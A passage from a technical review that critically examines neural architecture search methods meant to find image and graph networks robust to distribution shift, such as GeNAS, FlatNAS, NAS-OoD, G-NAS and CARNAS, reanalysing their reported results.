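The depth term is necessary because a poor network's loss can be very flat. Suppose the noise levels are 0.002, 0.01 and 0.02. A good network's loss might rise from 0.40 to 0.48 and then 0.68, while a poor network's loss rises from 1.60 to 1.62 and then 1.66. The slopes are 10 and 20 for the good network but only 2.5 and 4 for the poor one, so the poor network would win without the depth term. With $\lambda = 1$, the depth term adds 200 to the good network's total and 800 to the poor one's, so the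 good network wins.

Jeong and colleagues found the same pattern in NAS-Bench-201, a benchmark of 15,625 small image classifiers with published test accuracies. Each design assigns one of five operations to each of six connections. When they compared the best, middling and worst designs on CIFAR-100, the worst had the flattest minima, but at a high loss. On CIFAR-10, the score without its depth term had a Kendall's tau of only 0.18 with ID test accuracy. Tau rose to 0.40 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 0.60 at $\lambda = 1$, then fell to 0.58 at $\lambda = 16$.

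### How much flatness adds to the ranking

At $\lambda = 16$ the score depends mostly on loss, yet tau is only 0.02 below its best value. Jeong and colleagues also varied the noise levels, which gives a better estimate of how much flatness contributes. ImageNet16-120 is a version of ImageNet with 120 classes and images 16 pixels wide.

| Noise levels | Tau, CIFAR-10 | Tau, ImageNet16-120 |
|---|---|---|
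| 0.000001, 0.000005, 0.00001 | 0.576 | 0.552 |
| 0.0005, 0.001, 0.002 | 0.577 | 0.553 |
| 0.002, 0.01, 0.02 | 0.605 | 0.580 |
| 0.002, 0.02, 0.04 | 0.542 | 0.236 |

The noise in the first row is too slight to change the loss noticeably, and the depth term is a million times the loss, so the ranking in that row is effectively by validation loss. The best noise range improves on it by about 0.03 on each dataset, which on CIFAR-10 means ordering 80% of pairs correctly instead of 79%. Doubling the two higher noise levels worsens the ranking by much more than that, especially on ImageNet16-120.

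The designer of the roadside camera could tune the noise range this way, because computing tau with ID accuracy requires only ID data. But the range that best predicts accuracy on her pilot photographs may not best predict accuracy in fog. Jeong and colleagues measured tau with ID accuracy but not with accuracy on shifted data.

Adding noise only to the part of the network that varies between candidates, and not to the shared first and last layers, lowered tau from 0.605 to 0.561. Perturbing the weights along the directions of highest loss curvature gave a tau of 0.591, which was slightly worse than random noise, and took much more computation.

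### GeNAS on new and difficult photographs

For the tests on shifted data, Jeong and colleagues searched the much larger DARTS space, which is named after an earlier search method and contains about 10^18 designs. They searched on CIFAR-100, then trained the chosen designs from scratch on ImageNet. One of the scores they compared theirs with was the angle between a network's initial and trained weights, which indicates how quickly it learns. The table gives the accuracy of the networks that each score selected.

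| Score used in the search | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation accuracy | 75.37% | 62.84% | 3.91% |
| Angle | 75.00% | 62.95% | 3.81% |
| Angle and flatness | 75.72% | 63.32% | 4.37% |
| Flatness, with depth term | 76.05% | 63.38% | 5.65% |

The paper reports clean and shifted results in separate tables, but the parameter counts and amounts of computation match, so the rows almost certainly describe the same networks. Size does not explain the flatness search's advantage, because its network has 5.2 million parameters and the accuracy search's has 5.4 million.

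On ImageNet-V2, the flatness search beats the accuracy search by 0.54 points, less than its 0.68-point lead on ImageNet itself. A network that does better on ImageNet's photographs usually does better on ImageNet-V2's new ones by about as much, so this result is not evidence of extra robustness.

The gain on ImageNet-A is 1.74 points, well above the gain on clean images, but it comes from a single network. Both networks still misclassify more than 94% of these photographs. The network chosen by angle and flatness together gains only 0.46 points over the accuracy search. SDARTS-ADV, an earlier method that also favours flatness, reaches 4.24% accuracy. Clean accuracy predicts much of the order on ImageNet-A, with a tau of 0.71 across the seven networks that Jeong and colleagues tested. The slight losses on ImageNet-A in Trinh and colleagues' training experiments are also evidence against a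 general link with noise tolerance. The case would be much stronger if a second flatness search had also found a network with over 5% accuracy.

The gain on clean ImageNet is better supported. Jeong and colleagues ran searches on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and the flatness score beat validation accuracy by 0.63, 0.68 and 0.71 points respectively. But flatness can hardly explain the CIFAR-10 gain. According to the appendix of *GeNAS*, that search used noise levels between 0.00001 and 0.0001. At those levels the depth term is 100,000 times the loss, so with the default $\lambda$ of 1 the search ranked candidates almost purely by validation loss. It still gained about as much as the CIFAR-100 search, which used noise levels up to 100 times higher, so some of the advantage may come from ranking candidates by loss instead of accuracy.

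Chance may also play a part. The flatness search on ImageNet itself produced a network with 75.49% accuracy on ImageNet, which was unexpectedly 0.56 points lower than the network found on CIFAR-100. Changing the search data therefore affected accuracy almost as much as changing the score did.

### How FlatNAS measures noise tolerance

GeNAS adds noise of a fixed size, whereas FlatNAS uses multiplicative noise, which scales with the weights. Gambella and colleagues define the robustness of a design $x$ with trained weights $w$ as

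$$R(x,\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_z\left[E_{train}(w + \sigma z \circ w)\right] - E_{train}(w),$$

where $E_{train}$ is the training error and $z$ contains an independent standard normal number for each weight. They set $\sigma$ to 0.05, so a typical weight changes by about 5%, and average over 20 random draws. If the training error is 2% and averages 9% after the noise, $R$ is 7 points. Lower values mean greater tolerance, despite the name.

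$R$ alone has the same weakness as flatness without a depth term, so FlatNAS combines it with the validation accuracy $A$ and minimises

$$F_{AR} = \alpha(1-A) + \gamma(1-\alpha)R, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\sum_i A_i}{\sum_i R_i}.$$

The sums run over the candidates examined so far. The weight $\alpha$ controls how much clean error counts relative to $R$, and $\gamma$ is meant to put the two terms on the same scale.

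The printed formula does not do that, because multiplying by $\gamma$ gives the second term the same average size as accuracy, while the first term uses error. If the candidates average 90% accuracy, then at $\alpha = 0.5$ the error term averages 0.05 and the $R$ term 0.45. Cutting $R$ by a tenth then improves the objective nine times as much as cutting the error by a tenth. The two terms have equal size at $\alpha = 0.9$. The success of $\alpha = 0.5$ therefore doesn't support Gambella and colleagues' conclusion that both terms matter equally, unless their code differs from the formula.

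The search's second objective is to keep the number of parameters low, with an additional penalty for every parameter above a chosen limit. Its candidates come from a supernet based on MobileNetV3, a family of networks designed for phones. The candidates differ in depth, filter size, internal layer width and input resolution, which ranges from 128 to 224 pixels.

A genetic algorithm searches for designs that do well on both objectives. It starts with 100 candidates and adds eight in each of 30 rounds, evaluating 340 in all. It uses a surrogate model of $F_{AR}$ to help select which candidates to evaluate next.

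FlatNAS trains every candidate with ASAM, a variant of SAM, before measuring $R$. At each step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. This training flattens the minimum for a given design, and the search then chooses between designs partly by how flat their minima are.

### Results on corrupted images

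The comparison method is CNAS, an earlier search that trains candidates normally and scores them by accuracy. Gambella and colleagues also retrained the CNAS design with SAM to isolate the effect of the architecture. The corrupted test sets are CIFAR-10-C and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100-C.

| Data | Network | Clean error | R (points) | mCE | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FlatNAS, α = 0.1 | 9.81% | 7.85 | 35.26% | 5.63M |
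| CIFAR-10 | FlatNAS, α = 0.5 | 9.34% | 2.11 | 26.58% | 4.34M |
| CIFAR-10 | FlatNAS, α = 0.9 | 8.62% | 6.18 | 30.19% | 4.40M |
| CIFAR-10 | CNAS, retrained with SAM | 8.60% | 2.18 | 31.48% | 4.50M |
| CIFAR-10 | CNAS | 9.61% | 17.51 | 34.58% | 4.50M |
| CIFAR-100 | FlatNAS, α = 0.1 | 31.62% | 8.42 | 56.35% | 4.72M |
| CIFAR-100 | FlatNAS, α = 0.5 | 27.74% | 6.46 | 48.71% | 5.15M |
| CIFAR-100 | FlatNAS, α = 0.9 | 27.24% | 6.80 | 51.66% | 6.85M |
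| CIFAR-100 | CNAS, retrained with SAM | 29.11% | 7.72 | 50.76% | 5.19M |
| CIFAR-100 | CNAS | 29.59% | 26.59 | 53.93% | 5.19M |

The FlatNAS network with $\alpha = 0.5$ has the lowest mean corruption error on both datasets. On CIFAR-10 its error is 8.0 points lower than that of CNAS. Retraining the CNAS network with SAM reduces this gap by 3.1 points, and the remaining 4.9 points come from the architecture. On CIFAR-100 the gap is 5.2 points, and SAM reduces it by 3.2. The two networks have similar numbers of parameters on each dataset, so size alone does not explain the difference.

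Much of FlatNAS's advantage on CIFAR-10 seems to come from images with pixel noise. At the lowest severity of Gaussian noise, the error is 26% for FlatNAS and 63% for CNAS. For impulse noise, which replaces random pixels with extreme values, the errors are 31% and 67%. If the gaps were this large at every severity for all three kinds of pixel noise among the 15 corruptions, they would account for about seven of the eight points. Theory also suggests that tolerance of weight noise is most likely to help with small pixel changes.

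### Whether R explains the advantage

On CIFAR-10, the best FlatNAS network and the retrained CNAS network have almost the same $R$, 2.11 and 2.18, but their mean corruption errors are 26.58% and 31.48%. The FlatNAS network has slightly higher clean error, so most of the 4.9-point gap must come from something that neither $R$ nor clean accuracy measures. Retraining the CNAS design with SAM cut its $R$ from 17.51 to 2.18 but lowered its mean corruption error by only 3.1 points.

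The CIFAR-100 results fit better with the claim that $R$ predicts robustness. The best FlatNAS network there has both a lower $R$ and a lower mean corruption error than the retrained CNAS network. But its clean error is also 1.4 points lower, about two-thirds of the two-point difference on corrupted images.

Across the five networks, tau between $R$ and mean corruption error is 0.6 on both datasets. For clean error, it is 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 on CIFAR-100. Five networks are too few to tell these values apart, since a random ordering of five items gives a tau of at least 0.6 about 12% of the time. Two of the five networks also share an architecture.

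Leaving out the plain CNAS network gives a fairer comparison, because the other four were all trained with SAM and have different designs. This makes $R$ look better, with a tau of 0.67 on both datasets, compared with 0 and 0.33 for clean error. However, a random ordering of four items has a one in six chance of reaching at least 0.67. $R$ may contain information about robustness that clean accuracy lacks, but these results are weak evidence of that.

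It is also unclear how well the search optimised its own score. Setting $\alpha = 0.1$ puts the most weight on minimising $R$, yet the resulting networks have the highest $R$ of any trained with SAM, 7.85 on CIFAR-10 and 8.42 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the $\alpha = 0.5$ network has lower $R$, lower clean error and fewer parameters than the $\alpha = 0.1$ network, so it would have been the better choice at any value of $\alpha$.

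Gambella and colleagues say the corruption results at $\alpha = 0.1$ were poor because the search neglected clean accuracy. That can't be the whole explanation, because $R$ was worse too. With only 340 candidates, the search may have missed the better designs, or the surrogate may have predicted their performance inaccurately. The results at the three values of $\alpha$ therefore don't show what would happen if a search reduced $R$ further at the expense of accuracy.

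On CIFAR-10, the CNAS search did not measure $R$, but after retraining, its network has lower $R$ and lower clean error than two of the three FlatNAS networks. At least in this case, SAM training lowered $R$ more than searching for low $R$ did.

### Input resolution and repeated runs

The candidates in FlatNAS differ in input resolution, which makes their corruption errors hard to compare. CIFAR images are only 32 pixels wide, so every candidate works on enlarged copies. Gambella and colleagues reapplied the corruptions at each resolution, noting that enlarging the original corrupted images would not be equivalent. Networks with different input resolutions were therefore tested on different corrupted images. For example, a blur a few pixels wide hides less of a lorry in a 224-pixel image than in a 128-pixel one.

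On CIFAR-10-C, the errors under defocus blur and motion blur stay around 10% or below, close to the clean errors, even at the highest severity. These results suggest that enlarging the images matters, presumably because these blurs barely alter the enlarged images.

The published tables don't list the chosen resolutions, but the amount of computation is indirect evidence, because higher resolution increases the number of multiplications without adding parameters. On CIFAR-10, the best FlatNAS network uses 174 million multiplications per image, while the CNAS network uses 252 million with about the same number of parameters. Either a lower resolution or a different arrangement of layers could explain this. On CIFAR-100, the FlatNAS network uses more multiplications than the CNAS network, 338 million against 296 million. Resolution may have affected both comparisons, but it is impossible to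 tell in which direction.

Filter size is another possible cause. Gambella and colleagues observe that the FlatNAS networks tend to include more of the largest filters, which are seven pixels wide. A designer could test this without running a search by training the same network with different filter sizes at one resolution.

Each row in the table describes one network, and Gambella and colleagues report no repeated runs. Trinh and colleagues' training runs on ImageNet-C varied by far less than 4.9 points, but those runs used a different network and dataset, and the figures do not include variation between searches. A genetic search started from another random set of 100 candidates may well return a different design.

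FlatNAS already trains all 340 candidates in each search and records their values of $R$. Testing them all on corrupted images at a fixed resolution would have given a tau based on hundreds of candidates instead of five, and would have required some extra testing but no extra training.

### Flatness among neighbouring architectures

The same group later studied another kind of flatness in *Architecture-Aware Minimization (A²M)* (Gambella, Pittorino and Roveri, 2025). They change the design instead of the weights and measure how much accuracy falls. In NAS-Bench-201, two designs are neighbours if they differ in one operation, such as a pooling step in place of a filter. A design lies in a flat region if most of its 24 neighbours are about as accurate as it is.

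An earlier paper, *Neighborhood-Aware Neural Architecture Search* (2021), gave some reason to prefer such designs. It took the 100 designs in NAS-Bench-201 with the lowest validation error on CIFAR-10 and measured how much the error varied among each one's neighbours. Designs in flat regions, where the error varied little, had almost the same average validation error as those in sharp regions (14.55% and 14.57%), but they did better in the final tests, especially on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120.

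Gambella and colleagues also followed the shortest paths between pairs of designs that had similar accuracy and were three changes apart. The barrier between two designs is their average accuracy minus the lowest accuracy along the path. On CIFAR-10, the barrier was 0.24 points for a pair with about 94% accuracy and 54 points for a pair with about 75%. Good designs therefore seem to lie close together, while poor ones are more isolated.

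A²M uses this pattern to guide DARTS-style searches. In these searches, each connection applies all its possible operations and mixes their outputs. Architecture parameters $v$ control the mixture, and gradient descent adjusts them along with the network weights $w$. At the end, the search keeps the operations with the largest shares of the mixture.

A²M applies the idea behind SAM to $v$. It first takes a step that raises the validation loss $L$, then computes the gradient at the new point:

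$$\tilde{v} = v + \rho\nabla_v L(w,v), \qquad g = \nabla_v L(w,\tilde{v}).$$

It then moves $v$ in the direction opposite to

$$g + \rho\,\frac{\nabla_v L(w,v+\epsilon g) - \nabla_v L(w,v-\epsilon g)}{2\epsilon}.$$

The fraction estimates how fast the gradient changes near $v$, a measure of curvature. $\rho$ sets the size of the first step, and $\epsilon$ is fixed at 0.01. The method needs four gradient calculations for $v$ where ordinary DARTS needs one, but there are few architecture parameters, so a search takes only 1.1 to 1.3 times as long.

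Gambella and colleagues added A²M to seven search methods and ran each combination with five seeds in two search spaces. Average test accuracy rose by 3.60 points on CIFAR-10, 4.60 on CIFAR-100 and 3.64 on ImageNet16-120. A few large improvements account for most of these gains. About four-fifths of the CIFAR-10 gain comes from two methods that did very badly on NAS-Bench-201 without A²M. One of them, ordinary DARTS, averaged 72.85% with a standard deviation of 35 points, so some runs must have failed almost completely. With A²M it averaged 92.39%.

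A²M seems mainly to prevent failed searches. In the larger DARTS space, where the original methods already worked, its average gain on CIFAR-10 was only 0.09 points. The average gain was 0.23 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.83 on ImageNet16-120, where individual results ranged from a gain of 5.3 points to a loss of 3.1.

None of these experiments tests robustness to shifted data. The searches used CIFAR-10, and Gambella and colleagues then retrained the chosen designs from scratch on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120. For the roadside designer, that would be like retraining the network with labelled photographs from every new site. Gambella and colleagues list OOD robustness as future work. The theoretical reason to expect a benefit is also weaker here, because the argument that links corrupted images to weight changes does not cover a different choice of operations.

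### Later work and replications

Researchers are still interested in flatness as a search criterion, but they rarely test it on shifted data. In their 2026 survey, Gambella and colleagues list six flatness-based methods, including GeNAS and A²M, but give results on shifted images for only one of them, GeNAS. *SEAL* (2025) cites GeNAS, FlatNAS and A²M, but it is about searching for networks that learn new tasks over time, not robustness to an unseen shift.

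Weight noise has a more direct use in hardware design. Some chips store weights as electrical conductances, which drift after programming. Gambella and colleagues cite a case in which accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.75% to 10% within 1,000 seconds. An architecture search for such a chip can add noise that imitates the hardware and measure the resulting loss of accuracy. The noise then simulates a change that happens to the weights after deployment, rather than serving as a proxy for a change in the images. UAE, one method in their survey, found a network with 80.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 78.39% under simulated hardware noise.

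No independent group appears to have repeated the GeNAS or FlatNAS experiments on shifted data. The two methods also have not been compared on the same test, since GeNAS has results on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, while FlatNAS has results only on common corruptions.

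## Search experiments that make artificial shifts from the training data

A search can also alter the data instead of the weights, and favour designs that still work on the altered data. NAS-OoD does this with images, and some searches for graph networks use artificial graphs in a similar way. G-NAS, a search for object detectors, penalizes reliance on easily learned features instead of creating new images. In their papers, all of these methods beat the comparison networks on shifted test data. However, the papers' ablations, which remove one part of a method at a time, show that little of the improvement came from choosing a design for robustness.

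### How NAS-OoD works

A DARTS-style search adjusts its architecture parameters $v$ to lower the loss on validation images, which normally come from the same distribution as the training images. Bai, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *NAS-OoD*, replace these validation images with generated ones. Their generator $G$ is a network that takes a training image $x$ and a label $\tilde{k}$ for a new, invented domain, and outputs an altered image. The search then solves

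$$\min_v \max_G L_{val}(w^*(v), v, G(x,\tilde{k})), \quad \text{where} \quad w^*(v) = \arg\min_w L_{train}(w, v, x).$$

The generator makes images that the current network gets wrong, and the search looks for a design that gets them right. Solving this exactly would mean retraining the weights $w$ after every change of design. NAS-OoD instead takes one small step of size $\mu$ for each part in turn, where $\theta$ stands for the generator's own weights:

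$$w \leftarrow w - \mu\nabla_w L_{train}(w, v, x)$$

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \mu\nabla_\theta L_{val}(w, v, G(x,\tilde{k}))$$

$$v \leftarrow v - \mu\nabla_v L_{val}(w, v, G(x,\tilde{k}))$$

The plus sign in the second line means the generator's step raises the loss, while the other two steps lower it. Only real images are used to train the network's weights, so the generated images affect the result only through the choice of design. Ordinary data augmentation instead trains the network on the altered images.

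A generator trained only to raise the loss could turn every photograph into noise, so two further losses are added to prevent this. The first penalises any difference between the original image and the result of passing the altered image back through the generator to its original domain. The second penalises alterations that change the class predicted by a classifier trained beforehand on the training images.

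The second safeguard can also keep useful shifts out of the search. Suppose this classifier distinguishes lorries from cars by the angle of the light. If the generator gives a lorry evening light, the classifier labels it a car, and the penalty rises. Training therefore pushes the generator to leave the lighting unchanged, so the search never tests its candidates on lorries in the evening.

### What NAS-OoD gained

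Bai and colleagues used three datasets. NICO contains photographs of animals and vehicles in contexts such as water, snow and grass, with different contexts for training and testing. For PACS, they trained on three of the four styles and tested on the fourth. The third dataset contains fingerprints from the sensors of three phone brands. The competing methods all used ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million parameters.

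| Test data | ResNet-18, ordinary training | ResNet-18, best competing method | NAS-OoD | NAS-OoD parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICO | 75.19% | 82.67% | 85.16% | 3.13M |
| PACS | 79.05% | 82.80% | 84.23% | 3.36M |
| Fingerprints | 93.05% | 95.83% | 98.77% | 2.33M |

The paper gives the PACS result as 83.89% elsewhere. NAS-OoD performs best on all three with less than a third of the parameters, so size doesn't explain its advantage. The relative improvement is largest on the fingerprint data, where the error falls from 4.17% to 1.23%.

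The ten-point lead over ordinary training on NICO may partly reflect a weak baseline. In his thesis, Bai cites a benchmark of fourteen methods on seven datasets in which ordinary training beat most methods designed for unseen domains, once all of them were tuned fairly.

Running the same search with and without the generated images would measure how much they contribute. The closest comparisons to this were done on NICO.

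| Method | Accuracy on NICO |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen designs | 78.68% |
| DARTS | 79.61% |
| SNAS | 83.00% |
| ISTA-NAS | 83.63% |
| NAS-OoD without the return-trip loss | 83.86% |
| NAS-OoD | 85.16% |

SNAS and ISTA-NAS, like DARTS, search for architectures with high ordinary accuracy. Both beat every ResNet-18 method in the paper without using generated images. If ISTA-NAS differs from NAS-OoD only in lacking the generator, then the generator adds 1.5 points, and ordinary architecture search accounts for 8.4 of the ten points gained over ResNet-18. Without the loss that checks whether generated images can be mapped back to their original domain, the generator adds only 0.2 points.

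The architecture itself seems to matter more, assuming that Bai and colleagues trained all the models the same way. NAS-OoD beats the randomly chosen designs by 6.5 points. Some of this lead reflects better accuracy in general, though, because NAS-OoD also beats ResNet-18 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, by 95.28% to 93.02%.

Bai and colleagues also took the designs found on PACS and NICO, trained them on fingerprints, and tested them on a sensor that wasn't in the training data. The PACS designs reached between 97.7% and 98.4%, almost as good as the design found on fingerprints. But the design found on NICO's vehicles reached only 90.73%, worse than ResNet-18 with ordinary training. So a design that works well for vehicles in new surroundings may be a poor choice for a new sensor.

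### What a generator assumes about the future

Bai and colleagues report that the generated images tend to have different background patterns, textures and colours. The training and test images in their experiments differ mainly in the same ways. NICO puts the same animals on new backgrounds, a sketch lacks the texture and colour of a photograph, and a new sensor changes the texture of a fingerprint. The generator's changes were therefore a good guess at the shifts in these tests. They would be a worse guess if the roadside camera moved to a much higher pole, because the shapes of the vehicles would change.

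The objection that generated shifts presuppose a particular kind of shift also applies to weight noise. FlatNAS doesn't require the designer to choose changes of background, texture or colour, but the theory behind weight noise covers small changes to pixels, and FlatNAS seems to have gained most on images with pixel noise. A designer can look at generated images and judge whether they resemble what she expects, but she can't easily picture which photographs correspond to a 5% change in the weights.

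### G-NAS: one sunny source domain

In *G-NAS*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) study a situation very close to the roadside designer's. They train an object detector, which draws a box around each object and names it, only on sunny-day street scenes. They then test it in fog, rain at dusk, clear nights and rainy nights. The detector is based on Faster R-CNN, a standard design, and the search changes only the part that makes the final predictions.

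The idea behind G-NAS is that gradient descent learns the easiest features first. If white blocks are enough to identify most cars in the training images, the loss soon becomes small, and so does the gradient that would have taught the network what a car looks like. In fog, the baseline detector did indeed mistake large white patches for cars. To counter this, Wu and colleagues add a term to the training loss:

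$$L_g = \frac{1}{2}|\hat{y}_1|^2 - \frac{1}{2}|\hat{y}_2|^2.$$

Here $\hat{y}_1$ contains the outputs that name the object, and $\hat{y}_2$ contains the outputs that place the box. The first part penalises confident classifications, so the network can't reduce its loss much further by relying more heavily on one easy feature. In a simple two-class problem, the classification loss plus this penalty is lowest when the network is about 60% confident in the correct answer.

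The second part is harder to justify because it rewards large box outputs whether or not they are correct. If the correct output is 0.5, the box loss and this term add up to -0.125 for that output but -0.375 for an output of 1, so the wrong output gets the lower loss. The supporting theorem avoids this problem by treating both sets of outputs as multiples of the same quantity, so the penalty on one also limits the other. In a real detector, the two sets can vary separately. The theorem also assumes an infinitely wide network. The case for the loss therefore depends on the experiments, which don't test its two parts separately.

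The search updates the weights and the architecture parameters together on the training images, with $L_g$ included in the loss. It then keeps the strongest operation on each connection and retrains the whole detector with the same loss. Results are in mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects and reports fewer false ones. SRCD is the best earlier method.

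| Detector | Sunny day | Fog | Rainy dusk | Clear night | Rainy night | Average of the last four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 51.1 | 31.9 | 26.6 | 33.5 | 14.5 | 26.6 |
| SRCD | not given | 35.9 | 28.8 | 36.7 | 17.0 | 29.6 |
| G-NAS | 58.4 | 36.4 | 35.1 | 45.0 | 17.4 | 33.5 |

G-NAS has the best score in every condition. It beats Faster R-CNN by 7.3 points on sunny days and by an average of 6.9 points in the other conditions, so its absolute drop from sunny days to bad conditions is no smaller than Faster R-CNN's. The gain also varies by type of vehicle. In fog, it is 8.0 points for cars but only 1.3 for lorries.

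Most of the gain comes from the loss, $L_g$. With a randomly chosen design and no $L_g$, the detector averages 27.0 over the four shifted conditions. Searching for a design raises the average to 28.2, adding the loss without a search raises it to 31.1, and doing both raises it to 33.5. The search therefore adds 1.2 points without the loss and 2.4 with it, while the loss adds 4.1 points without the search and 5.3 with it. Wu and colleagues report one result per variant, and a different random design might have changed the comparison by a point or more. A designer could get most of the benefit by adding the loss to an existing detector and skipping the search.

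A practitioner would still have to set the weight of $L_g$. Wu and colleagues compared seven weights on the shifted test sets and found a rather sharp peak. The average is 33.5 at a weight of 1, but 31.1 at 0.1 and 31.4 at 2. The theorem also uses a weight of 1, so someone who trusted it could have picked the best value without using the shifted test sets.

G-NAS assumes that the easy features are the ones that will fail. This is plausible at night, when colour is much less useful, and G-NAS's largest gain (11.5 points over Faster R-CNN) is on clear nights. The night images are real photographs from the same collection as the training images. The rainy images are computer renderings and some of the fog is artificial, so these images are weaker evidence about real weather. The assumption could also be wrong, because overall size is an easy way to tell a lorry from a bicycle and probably survives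 fog better than fine detail.

Like FlatNAS, G-NAS and NAS-OoD tend to pick large filters, although the three searches use different scores. The evidence for G-NAS comes from one part of a single published design. A search for ordinary accuracy might also favour large filters in the same search spaces, so this doesn't yet show that large filters make a network robust.

### Graph networks that change with their input

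A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network updates each node using information from its neighbours, and different types of layer combine that information in different ways. The best layer type depends on the graph. *Graph Neural Architecture Search Under Distribution Shifts* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces GRACES, a method that computes a separate mixture of layer types for each graph, including graphs not in its training data.

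It begins by inferring hidden factors that distinguish the training graphs. An encoder made of several small graph networks turns each graph into a vector $h$. One part of the encoder learns to predict the share of nodes with exactly one neighbour, the next the share with two, and so on. These targets come from the graphs themselves and need no manual labelling. The last part has no such target and can capture other useful information. The encoder also learns to predict the class.

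Each layer type $o$ at layer $i$ has its own learned vector $q_o^i$. Its share of the mixture depends on how well that vector matches the graph:

$$p_o^i = \frac{\exp(h \cdot q_o^i/|q_o^i|)}{\sum_{o'} \exp(h \cdot q_{o'}^i/|q_{o'}^i|)}.$$

If three layer types have match scores of 2, 1 and 0, they get shares of 67%, 24% and 9%. The layer's output is the average of the three outputs, weighted by these shares.

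The main test is Spurious-Motif, an artificial set of 18,000 graphs. Each graph joins a large base (a tree, ladder or wheel) to a small motif (a cycle, house or crane), and the correct label is the motif. In the training data, each motif appears with its matching base with probability $b$. In the test data, bases and motifs are independent, so the base doesn't help predict the label. Random guessing among the three motifs gives 33% accuracy.

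*Data-Augmented Curriculum Graph Neural Architecture Search under Distribution Shifts* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a successor called DCGAS, and *Causal-aware Graph Neural Architecture Search under Distribution Shifts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced another called CARNAS. The table gives test accuracy in per cent over ten runs, with standard deviations for the three methods built for shifted graphs.

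| Method | b = 0.7 | b = 0.8 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer type | 50.8 | 46.7 | 46.4 |
| DARTS | 50.6 | 45.4 | 44.4 |
| GRACES | 65.7 ± 17.5 | 59.6 ± 17.4 | 50.9 ± 8.1 |
| DCGAS | 87.7 ± 6.1 | 75.5 ± 17.4 | 61.4 ± 16.3 |
| CARNAS | 94.4 ± 4.6 | 88.0 ± 13.8 | 87.2 ± 11.9 |

Qin and colleagues suggest that GRACES works by sorting graphs by their base, so that each mixture of layers deals mostly with one kind of base and the base can't help it tell the classes apart. This explanation is only half convincing, because if 90% of the tree-based training graphs carry the same motif, a mixture that handles only trees can predict the same class every time without using the motif and still be right for 90% of them. That may be why the advantage of GRACES shrinks to 4.5 points at $b = 0.9$.

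GRACES is also hardly an architecture search in the usual sense. When Qin and colleagues forced it to choose one layer type per layer instead of a mixture, accuracy at $b = 0.7$ fell from 65.7% to 42.8%, below the best single layer type. When it mixed the layer types in equal shares for every graph, accuracy was 52.8%. The gain therefore comes from mixing the layer types differently for each graph. The result is one large network that adapts to its input, and a designer could not extract a fixed architecture from it.

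### Artificial graphs

DCGAS adds a generator to this approach. The generator produces new graphs that resemble the training graphs, whereas NAS-OoD's aims to produce a shift. DCGAS also gives more weight to graphs whose loss varies a lot between designs, or between the original graph and its generated versions. At $b = 0.7$, accuracy is 72.4% with neither addition, 82.1% with the generator alone, 80.4% with the weighting alone and 87.7% with both. At $b = 0.9$, the generator alone adds about five points, which is less than the statistical uncertainty of that comparison.

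CARNAS does create an artificial shift. It scores the edges of each graph by importance and treats the top share as the part that determines the label. To imitate new environments, it blends the vector $H_c$ of this part with the vector $H_s$ of the leftover part of another graph:

$$H_v = (1-\mu)H_c + \mu H_s, \quad 0 < \mu < 1.$$

The training loss penalises choosing a different mixture of layers when the blend changes. CARNAS is therefore based on the assumption that future graphs will have familiar cores in different surroundings. The Spurious-Motif test graphs fit this assumption exactly, since they attach the same motifs to randomly chosen bases, so poor results there would be surprising.

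Spurious-Motif is also easier than the earlier example of the light and the lane, where both features predicted the training labels equally well. In Spurious-Motif, the motif predicts the training label perfectly and the base predicts it only 70 to 90% of the time, so the training data contain a reason to prefer the motif.

The molecule datasets are a fairer test because nobody designed their shift to fit the method. The test molecules have different structural frameworks from the training molecules. The scores below are ROC-AUC, the percentage chance that a network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing scores 50.

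| Method | HIV | SIDER | BACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer type | 77.1 | 59.8 | 78.9 |
| GRACES | 77.3 | 61.9 | 79.5 |
| DCGAS | 78.0 | 63.5 | 81.3 |
| CARNAS | 78.3 | 83.4 | 81.7 |

All the gains but one are small. The three methods together improve on the best single layer type by 1.3 points on HIV and 2.9 on BACE. The exception is on SIDER, a set of 1,427 molecules, where CARNAS scored 20 points above the previous best. Li and colleagues call this a breakthrough, but CARNAS gained less than half a point over DCGAS on each of the other two sets. Somebody should reproduce the SIDER result before anyone relies on it.

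### How much information each method uses

NAS-OoD meets the restriction to in-distribution data only on the loosest reading, because it uses several labelled source domains. Its formulas would still work with one domain, but Bai and colleagues report no experiment that tests this. On NICO, they also used shifted photographs indirectly. They reported the test accuracy from the point when accuracy was highest on the validation photographs, which show different contexts from the training photographs.

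The G-NAS search is much closer to what the roadside designer could do, because it uses one domain and doesn't need altered images. GRACES also needs only one set of labelled training graphs. DCGAS and CARNAS don't need domain labels either, but they fall under the looser reading because they train on artificial variants.

Pretraining is another source of information in the image experiments. All the detectors in the G-NAS comparison start from weights trained on ImageNet, as do the ResNet-18 networks that Bai and colleagues tested on PACS. The roadside designer can download such weights too, but they carry information from over a million photographs she did not take. When Bai and colleagues trained from scratch on PACS instead, ResNet-18's accuracy fell from 79.05% to 42.56%, and NAS-OoD reached only 53.80%. Starting from ImageNet weights helped far more than any choice of design in these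 experiments.

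## Whole search spaces tested on shifted data

Two groups have tested thousands of architectures on shifted images, instead of only the few that a search returned. They found that architectures with similar ID accuracy can differ by several points under shift. But no training-free score tested so far ranks vision transformers under shift better, on average, than parameter count does. Neither group tested the weight-noise scores that GeNAS and FlatNAS use.

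### What a whole-space test adds

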